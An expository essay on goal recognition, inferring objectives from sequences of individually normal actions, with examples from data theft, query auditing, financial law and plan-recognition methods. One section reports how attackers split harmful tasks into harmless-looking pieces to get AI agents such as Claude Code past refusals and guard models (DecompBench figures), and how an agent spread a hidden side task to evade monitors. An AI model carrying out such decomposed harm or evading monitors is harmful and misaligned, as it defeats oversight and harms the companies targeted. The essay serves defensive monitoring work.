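# Inferring objectives from sequences of individually normal actions

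## Actions, traces and objectives

Goal recognition means inferring what a person or program is trying to achieve from a record of its actions. Artificial intelligence researchers began studying it in the late 1970s. Albrecht and Stone's *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2018) traces its early use to dialogue systems that had to infer what their users wanted. Researchers later applied it to intrusion detection. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as inferring an agent's goal "from a partial sequence of its actions". In this literature, an "agent" can be a person or a piece of software. The narrower term "AI agent" means a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a database query or a shell command.

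Inferring an objective is harder when nothing in the record looks wrong. An action has action-level normality if it raises no concern when judged alone, because it is permitted, common or harmless by itself. In *Intention Modelling*, Spyrou and Darzentas (1996), who were designing an intrusion detector for a European research programme, worried about attacks made up of authorised actions "which when combined result in illicit tasks". They proposed judging a computer user by the whole task instead of asking whether the rules allowed each action.

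### An account that copies customer records

Consider a service account, a login that a program uses in place of a person, at a company with a customer database. One night the account reads the customer records, compresses them into a single file and writes the file to a storage area. It then either sends the file somewhere else or leaves it there. The account has permission for each step, and other accounts at the company do the same things every day.

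At least four objectives fit the reading, compressing and writing.

| Objective | Why someone would want the copy | What may happen to the copy next |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup | The database might fail | It stays in storage or goes to a second site |
| Migration | The company is changing systems | The new system, perhaps at another cloud provider, loads it |
| Monthly report | An analyst needs figures that hold still | A reporting program reads it, and the file stays or someone deletes it |
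| Taking the data out of the company | The records are worth money, or leverage | It goes to an outside address, or waits until someone fetches it |

Waiting for the account's next action may not reveal the objective. Both a migration and a theft can send the file outside the company, and a thief may leave the file in storage for weeks, where it looks exactly like a backup.

Security teams know the pattern in the last row of the table well. *Data Staged* (2017, revised May 2026), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes how intruders gather data in one place before removing it, partly to make fewer connections to their own machines and attract less notice. The group that researchers call Volt Typhoon used password-protected archives for this. Another entry, *Archive Collected Data*, records the command that the group ShinyHunters used to compress the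 data it had collected with a standard compression tool. According to both entries, preventive controls cannot easily stop the technique because it relies on ordinary features of the system, so defenders have to rely mainly on detection. One pattern that *Data Staged* recommends looking for is a script that copies files to a central directory and then runs an archiving program, but a backup script may do the same.

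### The vocabulary

An action is one recorded step by a person, program or AI agent, such as a file read or a tool call. A trace is the ordered record of an actor's actions. An objective is the outcome the actions are meant to achieve; researchers usually call this a "goal". A workload is the mix of tasks that a system carries out over a period. For example, an account that only runs the backup has a very narrow workload. A monitor is a person or system that reads a trace and decides whether to raise an alert.

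Traces have gaps, and a missing action can leave the objective unclear. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) gives a toy example in which an actor stacks lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. An observer who sees all six moves can tell that the word is RED. If the last move, placing R on E, goes unrecorded, more than one word remains possible. The customer records are similarly ambiguous after three actions, except that in the toy example the missing move would resolve the ambiguity.

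Nor does the objective have to belong to the actor whose name is on the trace. The program behind a service account has no purpose beyond the one that the people running it gave it, and an AI agent mostly takes its purpose from a user. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) deals with users who exploit this by decomposition: the user splits a harmful project into requests, none of which would accomplish it alone, and passes them to the agent one at a time. The agent's trace then serves an objective that no single request states. (How harmless parts can make a harmful whole is a subject in its own right, and the next section takes it up.)

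### Four questions about the same trace

People who investigate incidents tend to conflate four questions: what the actor did, what its instructions were, what it was trying to achieve, and what resulted. The trace records what the actor did, as far as it was logged. The instructions are recorded before the actor acts, in a ticket, a job description or a prompt, and together they make up the stated task, which is what the actor was asked or authorised to do. Investigators can establish the result by checking whether a copy exists and who holds it. Only the objective has no record of its own, so the observer has to infer it, and it is tempting to take it directly from one of the other three.

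It is easy to misjudge an objective by looking at the result or at whether the actions fit the stated task. Suppose a ticket asks for a backup, and an engineer's script makes one in a storage area that turns out to be open to the public internet. The actions match the task and the objective was honest, but the result is a leak. If a thief copies the records but the upload fails, the objective is harmful but no harm has occurred yet. An engineer who starts a migration a week before anyone approves it has gone outside her stated task without any bad purpose. Spyrou and Darzentas noticed in 1996 that when a computer user does something forbidden, it is usually a mistake and not an intrusion.

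Financial regulators have had to write these distinctions into law. In US futures markets, spoofing means placing a bid or offer with the intention of cancelling it before anyone can trade on it. Honest traders cancel orders too, so the cancellation proves little. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2013) said in its guidance that recklessness is not enough for this offence. To separate spoofing from legitimate trading, it would look at the market context, the person's pattern of trading and other relevant facts. A single order can violate the law if the intent was there, so the pattern serves purely as evidence of intent, which the regulator cannot observe. The CFTC also said that a trader whose orders at the close of the day substantially move the settlement price has not broken the rule on orderly closing unless the conduct also shows an intentional or reckless disregard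 for orderly trading.

For AI agents, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* separates purpose from execution by marking points in the trace. The "goal onset" is the agent's first message that commits to the harmful intent, and the "execution onset" is the first tool call at or after that message. If an agent at the company wrote that it would move the customer file to an outsider's address, that message would be the goal onset, and the tool call that sent the file would be the execution onset. The "evidence onset" is the first point at which the agent commits to anything harmful. The user's message never counts as the harm, since only the agent can act on it.

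### Whether the actor knows that someone is watching

How much a trace reveals depends a good deal on the actor's attitude to the observer. The standard terms come from Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1981), who distinguished keyhole from intended recognition. In keyhole recognition, the observer is "simply watching normal actions by the agent" (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 1999, *A New Model of Plan Recognition*). The actor does not know about the observer or, as Waern and Stenborg (1995) add in *A Simplistic Approach to Keyhole Plan Recognition*, does not care. In intended recognition, the actor cooperates. Kautz's chapter on plan recognition describes the actor as deliberately arranging its activities to make its intentions clear. Later writers added obstructed recognition, in which the actor knows about the observer and works against it.

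The customer-records account could be in any of these settings. A backup program runs the same way whether or not anybody reads the logs, so it is a keyhole case. An engineer who files a ticket and names the job "customer-backup" is cooperating. A thief who takes over the account and keeps the job name is obstructing. A monitor isn't told which setting applies, but the value of its evidence depends on the setting. For example, the job name is good evidence when it comes from the engineer but no evidence when it comes from the thief.

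Most of the available methods assume the keyhole setting. Albrecht and Stone found that "the vast majority" of methods current in 2018 did so, and Pereira restricts his own to it. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) also assumes it, giving the example of a high-altitude drone tracking targets on the ground, and leaves actors who know about the observer to future work. In 1995 Waern and Stenborg reported a general view that obstructed recognition offered too little information to be worth attempting. Even Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka's *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior* mostly assumes an adversary who is unaware of the observer or indifferent to it, which is probably reasonable for a careless thief.

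*Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents* (Geib and Goldman, 2001) is an early exception. Its hacker can hide some actions, and the observer fills the gaps with steps that the hacker's plan must have included. In one example, the observer sees only a break-in and a report that someone has deleted the event logs. Allowing for up to three hidden actions, the program constructed nine possible histories, and theft and vandalism came out equally likely. The method can handle missing steps, but it assumes that the steps it observes are what they appear to be, so it doesn't address a thief who hides nothing and makes each step look like part of a backup.

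### What a monitor can afford to flag

Four quantities describe how well a monitor performs and how difficult the detection task is. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful. The alert budget is the number of false alerts per day that reviewers can handle.

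High recall is easy to achieve if nothing else matters. A monitor that flagged every account that read, compressed and stored customer records would catch the thief, but it would also flag the backup every night, and the staff would eventually stop reading its alerts. Thefts of this kind are rare and backups are common, so on a system that produces many harmless traces, even a low false-positive rate can generate as many false alarms as the staff have time to review. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka describe the same problem for plan recognisers. A recogniser that selects the likeliest explanation will usually select the common, innocent one. Making it consider unlikely explanations multiplies false alarms, while setting a high threshold risks missing the attack.

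They also distinguish monitors that search for behaviour matching a known harmful plan from monitors that keep a library of normal plans and flag whatever fits none of them. In the example of the copied records, the first kind would flag the backup as well as the theft, because both involve reading, compressing and storing the records. The second kind would miss the theft if its library included the backup.

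### Who needs the inference, and why AI agents are harder to read

Security teams need to infer objectives from sequences of actions because, according to the MITRE entries, they cannot simply block the individual steps. AI model providers need this inference to tell whether a user's series of innocuous requests adds up to something the provider prohibits. For a regulator such as the CFTC, the inference is part of the legal case because spoofing requires intent.

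Inferring an actor's objective is easier when the actor has a settled routine. A payroll clerk opens the same few systems at about the same hours, with a rush at the end of the month. An employer can compare today's trace with a baseline, a statistical model of the actor's past behaviour. If the clerk suddenly reads the whole customer table, that stands out. An AI agent may fix a bug, draft an invoice and pull customer records for a sales report within the same hour because three people asked it to, so reading the customer table would not stand out from its usual work.

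Albrecht and Stone sort methods by whether they assume that an actor's behaviour is fixed or changing, where a changing actor adapts how it makes decisions based on what it has observed. An AI agent can be fixed in this sense, with the same model and settings all week, and still leave traces that have little in common because its workload varies.

People show a milder form of this. Waern and Stenborg watched five people read Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, and found that they changed strategy often and dropped a search when they grew bored. The commands made it easy to tell whether someone was browsing or searching, but much harder to tell whether they had found anything interesting. A long time spent on one article looked like interest, but several readers lingered because the text was cryptic and eventually decided that it was not relevant. The two researchers readily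 acknowledged that five people is a tiny sample. Their remedy was a recogniser that used only the last few actions, so that an abandoned task would not affect how it interpreted the next one. This remedy has a drawback for the customer records, because if the account makes the copy on Monday and sends it on Friday, the recogniser never considers the two actions together.

In *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition*, Huber, Durfee and Wellman accept that one action can serve many goals and so cannot settle which goal is behind it. But they expect a sequence of actions to reduce the number of plausible goals, as explanations that fit all or most of the actions gain support. Waern and Stenborg were less sure. They warned that many patterns of action look the same whatever the task, and that anyone building a recogniser should first find out which goals are recognisable at all. This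 leaves open how far an observer can infer objectives from traces when each action is normal and the workload varies.

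## When each action is normal and the total is not

People call an action normal for at least three reasons: the rules allow it, the actor does it often, or it does no damage by itself. These properties are independent, so the service account that copies customer records could take an action that has any one of them without the other two.

| What the account does | Permitted | Frequent | Harmless in isolation |
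|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the customer table, using a right that an administrator granted years ago and nobody has needed since | Yes | No | No |
| Sends the full customer file every Friday to a contractor who, under company policy, may not have it | No | Yes | No |
| Tries, once, to list the contents of another team's empty test folder | No | No | Yes |

A company usually checks each property with a different tool. Access control checks permission, a baseline checks frequency, and a guard model, which is a language model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, checks for harm. An action can pass one check and fail the others, so "the logs look normal" is of little use unless we know which check was run. When a thief uses the account to read, compress and store the customer records, each step passes all three checks because the account has permission, the nightly backup takes the same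 steps, and a file in the company's own storage has not yet harmed anyone.

### What counts as decomposition

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* gives a formal definition of decomposition. A user with a harmful intent h splits it into requests q₁, q₂, …, qₖ such that

q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, and qᵢ ⊭ h for every i.

The symbol ⊨ can be read here as "is enough to accomplish". The requests together accomplish the harmful intent h, and no single request does. The same paper also describes this in terms of probability, where the probability of h is close to zero given one message alone but approaches one given that message and everything before it. Padding the set with unrelated requests doesn't change this, because the original requests are still enough for h. For one part of the benchmark, the researchers inserted harmless requests at random between the harmful ones, so that a monitor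 could not rely on finding the harmful ones next to each other.

The two conditions describe what a set of requests can bring about, which is not the same as what anyone wants. Reading, compressing and sending the customer file is enough for a theft even when the account is carrying out a migration. (A later section deals with telling such objectives apart.)

Decomposition is different from a single harmful action buried in a long trace, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the account runs 400 commands in a night and one of them erases the audit log, the record of who did what. The benchmark's term for this is "direct harm", because one message accomplishes the harmful intent on its own. A filter can catch it without any memory, as long as it checks all 400 commands equally thoroughly.

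Harm can also build up with no objective behind it. Suppose 25 teams share a storage area with room for 10 terabytes, and each team runs a legitimate job that writes half a terabyte. Together the jobs need 12.5 terabytes, so the storage fills up and the nightly backup fails. Searching the traces of these jobs for a culprit's plan would not help an investigator, because no one planned the failure.

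The cases differ in what happens when a single action is removed. Removing the command that erases the log prevents the harm, and anyone who reads that command can see why. Removing one piece of a decomposition usually prevents the harm too, but no piece looks harmful on its own. In the storage example, removing any one job still leaves 12 terabytes of demand, so the backup fails anyway.

### Two totals that reveal a salary

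Databases offer a clear example of how queries that are harmless individually can be harmful together. A payroll database might give managers totals but never one person's pay. A manager asks for the total pay of the ten people in a department and gets 612,000. She then asks for the total for everyone except Omar and gets 548,000. The difference, 64,000, is Omar's pay.

Both queries are permitted and ordinary, and neither reveals a salary by itself. A rule that every total must cover at least five people would not help, because both totals do. The company also can't single out one query as the bad one, because if the manager had asked them in the opposite order, the total for all ten would have revealed Omar's pay.

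Researchers saw early that the security of such a database depends on the whole series of queries. Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982), in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, required that no sequence of queries be enough to infer protected information about an individual. One way to meet this requirement is query auditing. The system logs every query it answers and, before answering a new one, checks whether the new answer, combined with the old ones, would disclose protected information.

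Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Auditing Interval-Based Inference*, describe how Chin and Ozsoyoglu's system, Audit Expert, carries out this check. It keeps a table with a row for each query and a column for each person, marking a one if the query included that person and a zero if it didn't. It then adds and subtracts rows to reduce the table to a standard form. If a row ends up with a single one and zeros everywhere else, the user can work out that person's value. In the payroll example, subtracting the row for the nine people from the row for all ten leaves a one only in Omar's column. Checking a new query takes little computation, at most on the order of n² steps for a database of n people.

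Audit Expert's check takes little compute partly because it looks only for exact values and ignores what the user already knows about the possible range. In an example from Li and colleagues, car models A and C together sold 200, and models A and B together sold 4,200. Since sales cannot be negative, A sold between 0 and 200, so B sold between 4,000 and 4,200. The user now knows B's sales to within about 5 per cent, yet Audit Expert would report no disclosure. To catch such cases, an auditor has to compute the smallest and largest value each hidden figure could take given all the answers so far. Li and colleagues estimate that the work for m queries then grows as mn⁵·⁵, compared with mn² for Audit Expert.

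### Why auditing can be intractable

Yes-or-no data are harder still. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give three equations that show why. In payroll terms, suppose the secret is whether each of four employees claimed sick pay. A manager learns that exactly one of Ann, Ben and Will claimed, exactly one of Ben and Zoe, and exactly one of Ann and Zoe. If Ann had claimed, Zoe would not have, so Ben would have, and the group of Ann, Ben and Will would contain two claimants. So Ann did not claim, and therefore Zoe did, Ben did not, and Will did. The three counts, each harmless alone, together expose all four people. If the hidden values could be any real numbers, the same equations would have many solutions and would not reveal any one person's value.

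The manager had to reason through cases to reach that conclusion, and with hundreds of employees there would be many more cases. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2003), in *Auditing Boolean attributes*, studied how hard this is in general. Jonsson and Krokhin (2008), in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*, restate the problem as deciding whether, given the sums of various subsets of a set of hidden values, any of those values is the same in every solution. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this problem is coNP-complete when the values are 0 or 1, which means that no known method solves it quickly for every set of queries, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

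The result concerns the worst case, so auditing can still be feasible. Li and colleagues point out that standard solvers often handle problems of this class. They also prove that auditing whole-number data is tractable if each query covers an unbroken range, such as everyone aged 30 to 40. An auditor can also stay safe by refusing any query it cannot quickly clear, though it will also refuse some harmless ones.

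Query auditing is about the easiest case of detecting when harmless steps add up to a harmful result. The log is complete, and both the queries and what counts as a disclosure are precisely defined. An AI agent's trace has none of these properties, so monitoring agents is probably at least as hard as auditing queries.

Refusing a query can itself disclose information. In another of Shmatikov's examples, a user learns that three numbers add up to 15 and then asks for the largest. The auditor refuses because the answer would reveal a number exactly. That happens only when all three numbers are 5, so the refusal tells the user what they are. An auditor can prevent this by basing its decision only on the queries and the earlier answers, without looking at the answer it is about to give. The user could have predicted its refusals, so she learns nothing from them. Such an auditor has to refuse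 the question about the largest number even when the numbers are 3, 4 and 8, where an answer would have done no harm.

### Cash deposits, where the law asks about purpose

Under US law, splitting up a cash deposit can be a crime even when depositing the total at once would be legal. Banks must report any cash transaction over $10,000 to the government, according to *31 U.S. Code § 5324*, a guide by the law firm Federal Criminal Defense Advocates. If someone deposits $36,000 in cash at once, the only consequence is a report. If she makes four deposits of $9,000 to avoid the report, she commits the crime of structuring. This applies even if the money comes from a lawful source, according to *§ 5324* (Combs, 2026), also written by a lawyer for prospective clients.

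A restaurant that takes in $9,000 a day and banks it every evening leaves much the same record as someone who splits up deposits to evade reporting requirements. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* separates the two by purpose, making the acts it lists crimes when a person does them "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements". As with spoofing in futures markets, the pattern of transactions is only evidence of that purpose.

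Congress has reduced what prosecutors must prove about the depositor's state of mind. When the statute took effect in January 1987, it required that the offender act willfully. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court read this to mean that the defendant must have known that structuring was illegal, so proving that he meant to avoid the report was not enough. Congress deleted the requirement the same year in response. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*, for offences completed after 23 September 1994, prosecutors need only prove that the defendant acted to evade the reports.

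The amended law requires an inference only about whether the person was avoiding the report, not about what the money was for, and the way she split it may be good evidence of that. Deposits of $9,900, $9,800 and $9,950 at three branches on one afternoon are hard to explain otherwise. The amount matters mostly for the sentence. The maximum is five years in prison, or ten if the offence is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months, according to the text in FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*.

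Splitting is less suspicious when it involves requests to an AI agent, because people naturally give an agent work one request at a time. There is also no equivalent of the $10,000 threshold for the requests to cluster below.

### Splitting work given to AI agents

Attackers have already used this method. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign, labelled GTG-1002, whose operators used its coding agent, Claude Code. According to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026), they divided a complex operation into phases and subtasks and had the agent carry them out over many interactions.

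The same researchers built a benchmark, DecompBench, to measure how well such splitting works. It contains 253 harmful tasks in a simulated company with databases, file storage, a code repository and a chat system. The tasks fall into eight categories, and nearly half involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. A language model split each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average. The researchers then showed each subtask to three guard models, without the other subtasks or the overall task. The guard models labelled 97.3, 96.5 and 97.0 per cent of the subtasks harmless. People who checked a sample of 150 subtasks agreed with the guard models at least 94 per cent of the time.

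Next, the researchers gave each task to seven AI agents, first whole and then in pieces, clearing the conversation between pieces. Six behaved similarly. The seventh, the small open model Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused relatively little to begin with.

| | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks refused, six agents | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Tasks fully completed, six agents | At most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
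| Tasks refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Tasks fully completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

A split task counted as refused if the agent declined at least one piece. When split tasks failed, it was usually because the agent made a mistake operating the software. Refusals accounted for at most 32.1 per cent of the failures.

Kothamasu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could skip the splitting by using a model without safeguards. They used a small Llama model whose refusals had been removed. It refused none of the 253 tasks but failed to complete any. This was only one weak model, and a stronger one without safeguards might well do better, but the result helps explain why attackers split tasks for capable agents that would refuse the whole task.

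The researchers set out to produce subtasks that look harmless, so the 97 per cent figure shows that they succeeded, but doesn't estimate how often real attackers do. It also applies only to single subtasks. If the guard models' verdicts on the subtasks were independent, a task with six subtasks would have a 0.97⁶, or about 83 per cent, chance of passing unflagged, so a guard model would flag something in roughly one harmful task in six. That would be useful only if the same model flagged ordinary requests much less often.

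### Does a filter on single actions always fail?

These cases suggest a general argument that no filter that judges actions one at a time can stop cumulative harm. The argument has four premises.

1. A filter that judges actions singly gives the same verdict on the same action, whatever came before.
2. Every action in the harmful set also occurs in legitimate work.
3. The filter must let legitimate work through.
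4. If every action in the set goes through, the harm occurs.

So the filter does not stop the harm. In the payroll example, a finance officer has a good reason to want the total for all ten people, and someone else has a good reason to want the total for the nine other than Omar. A database that always answers both requests will reveal Omar's salary.

The argument is valid, and the premise that a filter ignores history is true by definition. The premise that every action has a legitimate use is the most doubtful, because real attackers often cannot avoid a step that looks bad by itself. In one trace from *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, the agent sends employees a deceptive email to collect their passwords, well before it mails the stolen data to the attacker. Few legitimate jobs involve sending such an email. Steps like this probably partly explain why a monitor that read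 only the current message still caught 78 per cent of the benchmark's harmful decompositions, with a false-positive rate of at most 10 per cent.

Whether an action has a legitimate use also depends on how much detail the filter checks. Plenty of honest jobs send a file outside the company, but very few send the customer file to an address registered yesterday. A filter that checks the destination can block that action without a record of earlier actions. A careful thief will then choose details that honest jobs share, such as an account with the cloud provider the company already uses.

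A company can also choose to block some legitimate work. For example, it could bar every service account from sending files outside the company and have an engineer carry out migrations by hand. That stops some thefts but makes work harder for honest staff, and it may be the right choice for a few very sensitive tables.

One premise is that the harm occurs if every action goes through. In DecompBench, agents failed at many of the tasks they did not refuse, but a defender cannot count on this because agents are getting better at operating software.

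The argument therefore supports only the claim that a filter on single actions fails against harmful sets in which every action has a legitimate use that the company is unwilling to give up. The filter can still be quite useful against other sets.

### Keeping a record across actions

A filter that also checks past queries, as query auditing does, would catch the manager who asks for both totals. But Li and colleagues describe auditing as logging each user's queries, so if the manager asks for one total and a friend in another department asks for the other, each log contains a single harmless query.

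AI providers have the same problem. Kothamasu and colleagues discuss a proposed defence that stores a user's most recent requests and checks whether together they amount to something harmful. They object that an attacker can open several accounts, or send different pieces of the task to different companies' models. In their experiments, they imitated this by clearing the agent's conversation between subtasks. An attacker can also spread the requests out over time. If the store holds only the last 50 requests, it no longer has one from three weeks ago if the user has made 50 others since.

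An AI agent can also spread a task by passing pieces to other agents. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that monitoring each of these agents separately has the same limitation as reading one message at a time. The natural place to watch is the trace of the agent that hands out the work, because it contains every piece, but the company must control that agent. If an outsider controls it, the company sees only the requests that reach its own systems.

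Merging everyone's records into one history would stop the two colleagues, but most of the people the auditor then refused would be honest. Once the finance officer had received the total for all ten people, the auditor would have to refuse the total for the nine to anyone who asked, for as long as the salaries stayed the same. A provider could instead merge only the accounts that seem to belong together, but it would then also have to infer from behaviour who is behind each account.

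It may help to keep a log for each table or file at risk. In DecompBench, the pieces of a task had no shared conversation and were connected only through changes to the company's files and databases. A log for each table or file would bring together actions that a log for each account would keep apart. For example, the customer file's log could show that one account had read the records, another had compressed them and a third had sent them out. The log ends when the file leaves the company's systems.

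Memory also costs money. In a trace of 100 messages, a monitor that rereads the whole trace whenever a message arrives reads 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 messages, compared with 100 if it reads each message once. Even with a longer record, a monitor may not connect the actions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* cites experiments by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several batches of code changes. Monitors that just had more history to read missed it, and only a monitor that kept a running account of suspicious signs caught it.

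### Capping the total

Another approach is to limit the actions' combined effect instead of inferring their purpose. If each of the 25 teams could store at most 0.3 terabytes, the 10 terabytes of storage would never fill, because together the teams could use only 7.5. The limit would work equally well against carelessness and malice, so the company would not need to know anyone's objective. A cap on the shared total, rather than on each account, also removes the advantage of using several accounts.

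Caps work best when legitimate use stays well below the harmful amount. Suppose the customer table has 200,000 records and no sales employee needs more than a few hundred a day. With a cap of 5,000 records a day, stealing the table through a salesperson's account would take 40 days, which gives the company time to notice. The same cap is useless for the service account because the nightly backup has to read all 200,000 records, so a thief who controls that account can take as much as the backup does.

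The company must also be able to count the harm, and many harms have no natural unit. Counting queries would not protect Omar's salary, because two well-chosen queries can reveal it, while a manager could ask for the same total a thousand times and learn nothing new. For yes-or-no data, one query can be enough. Shmatikov notes that if each person's value is 0 or 1 and two people's values add up to 2, both values must be 1.

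Database researchers have got around this by measuring privacy loss, which they can add up across queries. Shmatikov lists adding random noise to the answers as an alternative to auditing, and differential privacy builds on that idea. Each noisy answer has a known privacy loss, and the database stops answering when the sum reaches a fixed limit, called the privacy budget. With a budget of 1 and a loss of 0.1 for each total, the company could answer ten totals for all its managers combined, regardless of who asked or why. The managers would get slightly inaccurate figures, and they would get no more totals after the tenth.

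Nobody has a comparable unit for most of what an AI agent can do in a company. One action in DecompBench inserts a backdated row into an audit log. The count of rows rises by one whether an administrator is restoring a lost entry or an intruder is covering up a theft.

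## How goal recognition works back from actions to goals

When a company cannot measure the combined harm of a series of actions, it has to work out what the actions are for. A goal recogniser is a program that starts with a list of candidate goals and a description of how an actor could reach each one. It then scores each goal by how well it explains the observed actions. The main methods differ in where the descriptions come from. In the oldest method, people write out the plans for each goal by hand.

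### Plan libraries

A plan library lists the sequences of actions that achieve each goal. The entry for a nightly backup might be "read the customer records, compress them, write the file to storage". The entry for theft might be the same steps followed by "send the file outside". The recogniser looks for entries that contain the actions in the trace.

Kautz gave the first formal description of this process in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition*. His library is a hierarchy in which some events are steps of larger events and others are special cases of more general ones. Backup, migration and theft could all be special cases of "copy the customer table". After the read and the compression, the recogniser can conclude that the account is copying the table without guessing why. Kautz's rule for drawing conclusions, "minimum covering entailment", favours explanations with as few separate plans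 as possible, so the recogniser treats a read, a compression and a write as one backup rather than the beginnings of three unrelated jobs.

Logic of this kind rules explanations in or out but doesn't rank the ones that remain. Bayesian methods rank them by probability. They start with a prior, the probability of each goal before the observer has seen any actions, and multiply it by the likelihood, the probability of seeing the observed actions if that were the goal. Dividing each product by the sum of the products for all the goals gives the posterior, the probability of each goal given those actions.

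Charniak and Goldman (1993) used this approach to work out what characters in stories were doing. For each set of observations, their program built a new belief network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and carry probabilities. *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition* describes a program that instead converts the plans themselves into a network before the observer has seen anything, with arrows from each goal to the actions it would cause and from each action to the next. Plans don't come with probabilities, so someone has to estimate them, count how often each action has served each goal, or treat the alternatives as equally likely.

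The paper's example is a military patrol in which two soldiers take turns advancing and keeping watch. When one sees the other reach the next stop on the route, the network assigns a probability of 0.69 to the second soldier being in the middle of an ordinary advance. It also assigns 0.49 to his dealing with an enemy, because that goal had a high prior. If he then takes cover, the probability that he has completed the advance rises to 0.83. If he had instead left the route and gone into foliage, the probability that he was hiding would be close to 1, and the probability that he had detected an enemy would be 0.64. Going into cover is therefore evidence for different goals depending on the move before it.

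Pereira describes library methods as fast and accurate but laborious to set up, because someone has to encode every possible plan in advance. That might take an afternoon for a backup account, but nobody could encode every plan for an AI agent with a shell, which can copy a table in hundreds of ways.

### Planning in reverse

Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replace the library with a planner. A planner is a program that finds a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal, using a description of what each action requires and changes. People then only have to describe the actions, because the planner generates the plans.

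Their 2009 method kept a goal only if one of the optimal plans for reaching it contained the observed actions. This discards the true goal as soon as the actor wastes a step. In one of their examples, an actor wanders across a grid towards one of six destinations. Its path is not part of a shortest route to any of them, so the 2009 method would have ruled out all six. Their 2010 method ranks the goals instead. Three of the destinations rank highest early in the walk, then two, and by the eleventh step only the right one.

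Let O stand for the observed actions in order, and G for a candidate goal. The method works as follows.

1. Find the cost of the cheapest plan for G that includes O.
2. Find the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not include O.
3. Subtract the first cost from the second to get D, the extra cost of avoiding what the actor did.
4. Turn D into a likelihood, and combine it with the prior.

An ordinary planner doesn't take observations as input, so the method adds a marker to the description for each observed action. Each marker becomes true only when the actor has performed that action and all the earlier observed ones in order. The planner finds a plan that includes the observed sequence O if the goal also requires the last marker to be true, and a plan that doesn't if the goal requires it to be false. Other actions can come between the observed ones, so the method tolerates gaps in the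 trace.

The likelihood rests on an assumption about how actors choose. A plan's probability falls exponentially with its cost, at a rate b that says how strongly the actor prefers cheap plans. With b = 1, a plan with one extra step is about 37 per cent as likely. Given the goal G, the probability of O is then proportional to exp(−b × cost with O), and the probability of not O is proportional to exp(−b × cost without O). The two must add up to 1, which gives

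P(O given G) = 1 / (1 + exp(−bD)).

If D is zero, avoiding the observed actions costs the same as doing them, and the likelihood is one half. A large positive D means an efficient actor with this goal would have acted as observed, so the likelihood is close to 1. A large negative D means the observed actions were a detour, so the likelihood is close to 0.

### The customer records, with numbers

Suppose the account is either backing up the customer records or taking them out of the company, and that it is taking them out on one night in a thousand. Suppose too that the table is so large that every plan for either goal has to start by reading it, compressing it and writing the file to storage. Those three actions then have a likelihood of 1 under both goals, so the odds that the account is taking the records out of the company stay at 1 to 999.

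Then the account sends the file to an outside address. It has to open a connection first, which the log doesn't record, so any plan that includes all four observed actions takes five steps. A backup could have stopped after three. A thief who avoided this address would have needed a longer route, say eight steps. With b = 1, the results are as follows.

| Goal | Steps with the four actions | Steps without them | D | Likelihood |
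|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the data out | 5 | 8 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Backup | 5 | 3 | −2 | 0.12 |

The observed actions are eight times as likely under theft as under backup, so the odds of theft rise from 1 to 999 to about 8 to 999. The posterior probability of theft is 0.001 × 0.95 divided by (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.12), or about 0.8 per cent. The fourth action is correctly treated as a sign of theft, but a backup is still far more likely. A later section discusses what such small probabilities mean for alerts. Theft would become the more likely explanation only if the sending were about seven steps out of the way for a backup, instead of two.

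The posterior also depends on b, which the observer has to choose. It is 0.3 per cent with b = 0.5 and 5.3 per cent with b = 2. A security team could estimate b from past traces of an account that always does the same job, but it would have little such data for a new AI agent.

The formula uses only the optimal plan of each kind and doesn't account for how many plans are equally good. Ramírez and Geffner describe a goal with four optimal plans, only one of which includes the observed actions. An actor choosing among them at random would produce those actions a quarter of the time, but the formula gives a likelihood of one half. This simplification causes little error when one plan is clearly better than the rest, and more when many plans are equally good.

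### How well it does on test problems

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six sets of problems, including block-stacking, deliveries and network intrusion. They picked a goal, generated a plan for it, and gave the recogniser between 10 and 100 per cent of the actions. With exact costs and half of the actions, the true goal was always among those the recogniser ranked highest. With a tenth, it was among them in 75 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the problem set.

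A goal "among those ranked highest" may be tied with several others. In the block-stacking problems, which had 20 candidate words, an average of six words tied for first place when a tenth of the actions had been observed. In the intrusion problems, which had 15 candidate goals and plans of about 20 actions, the number of goals in first place averaged 1.8 at a tenth of the actions and one from half onwards.

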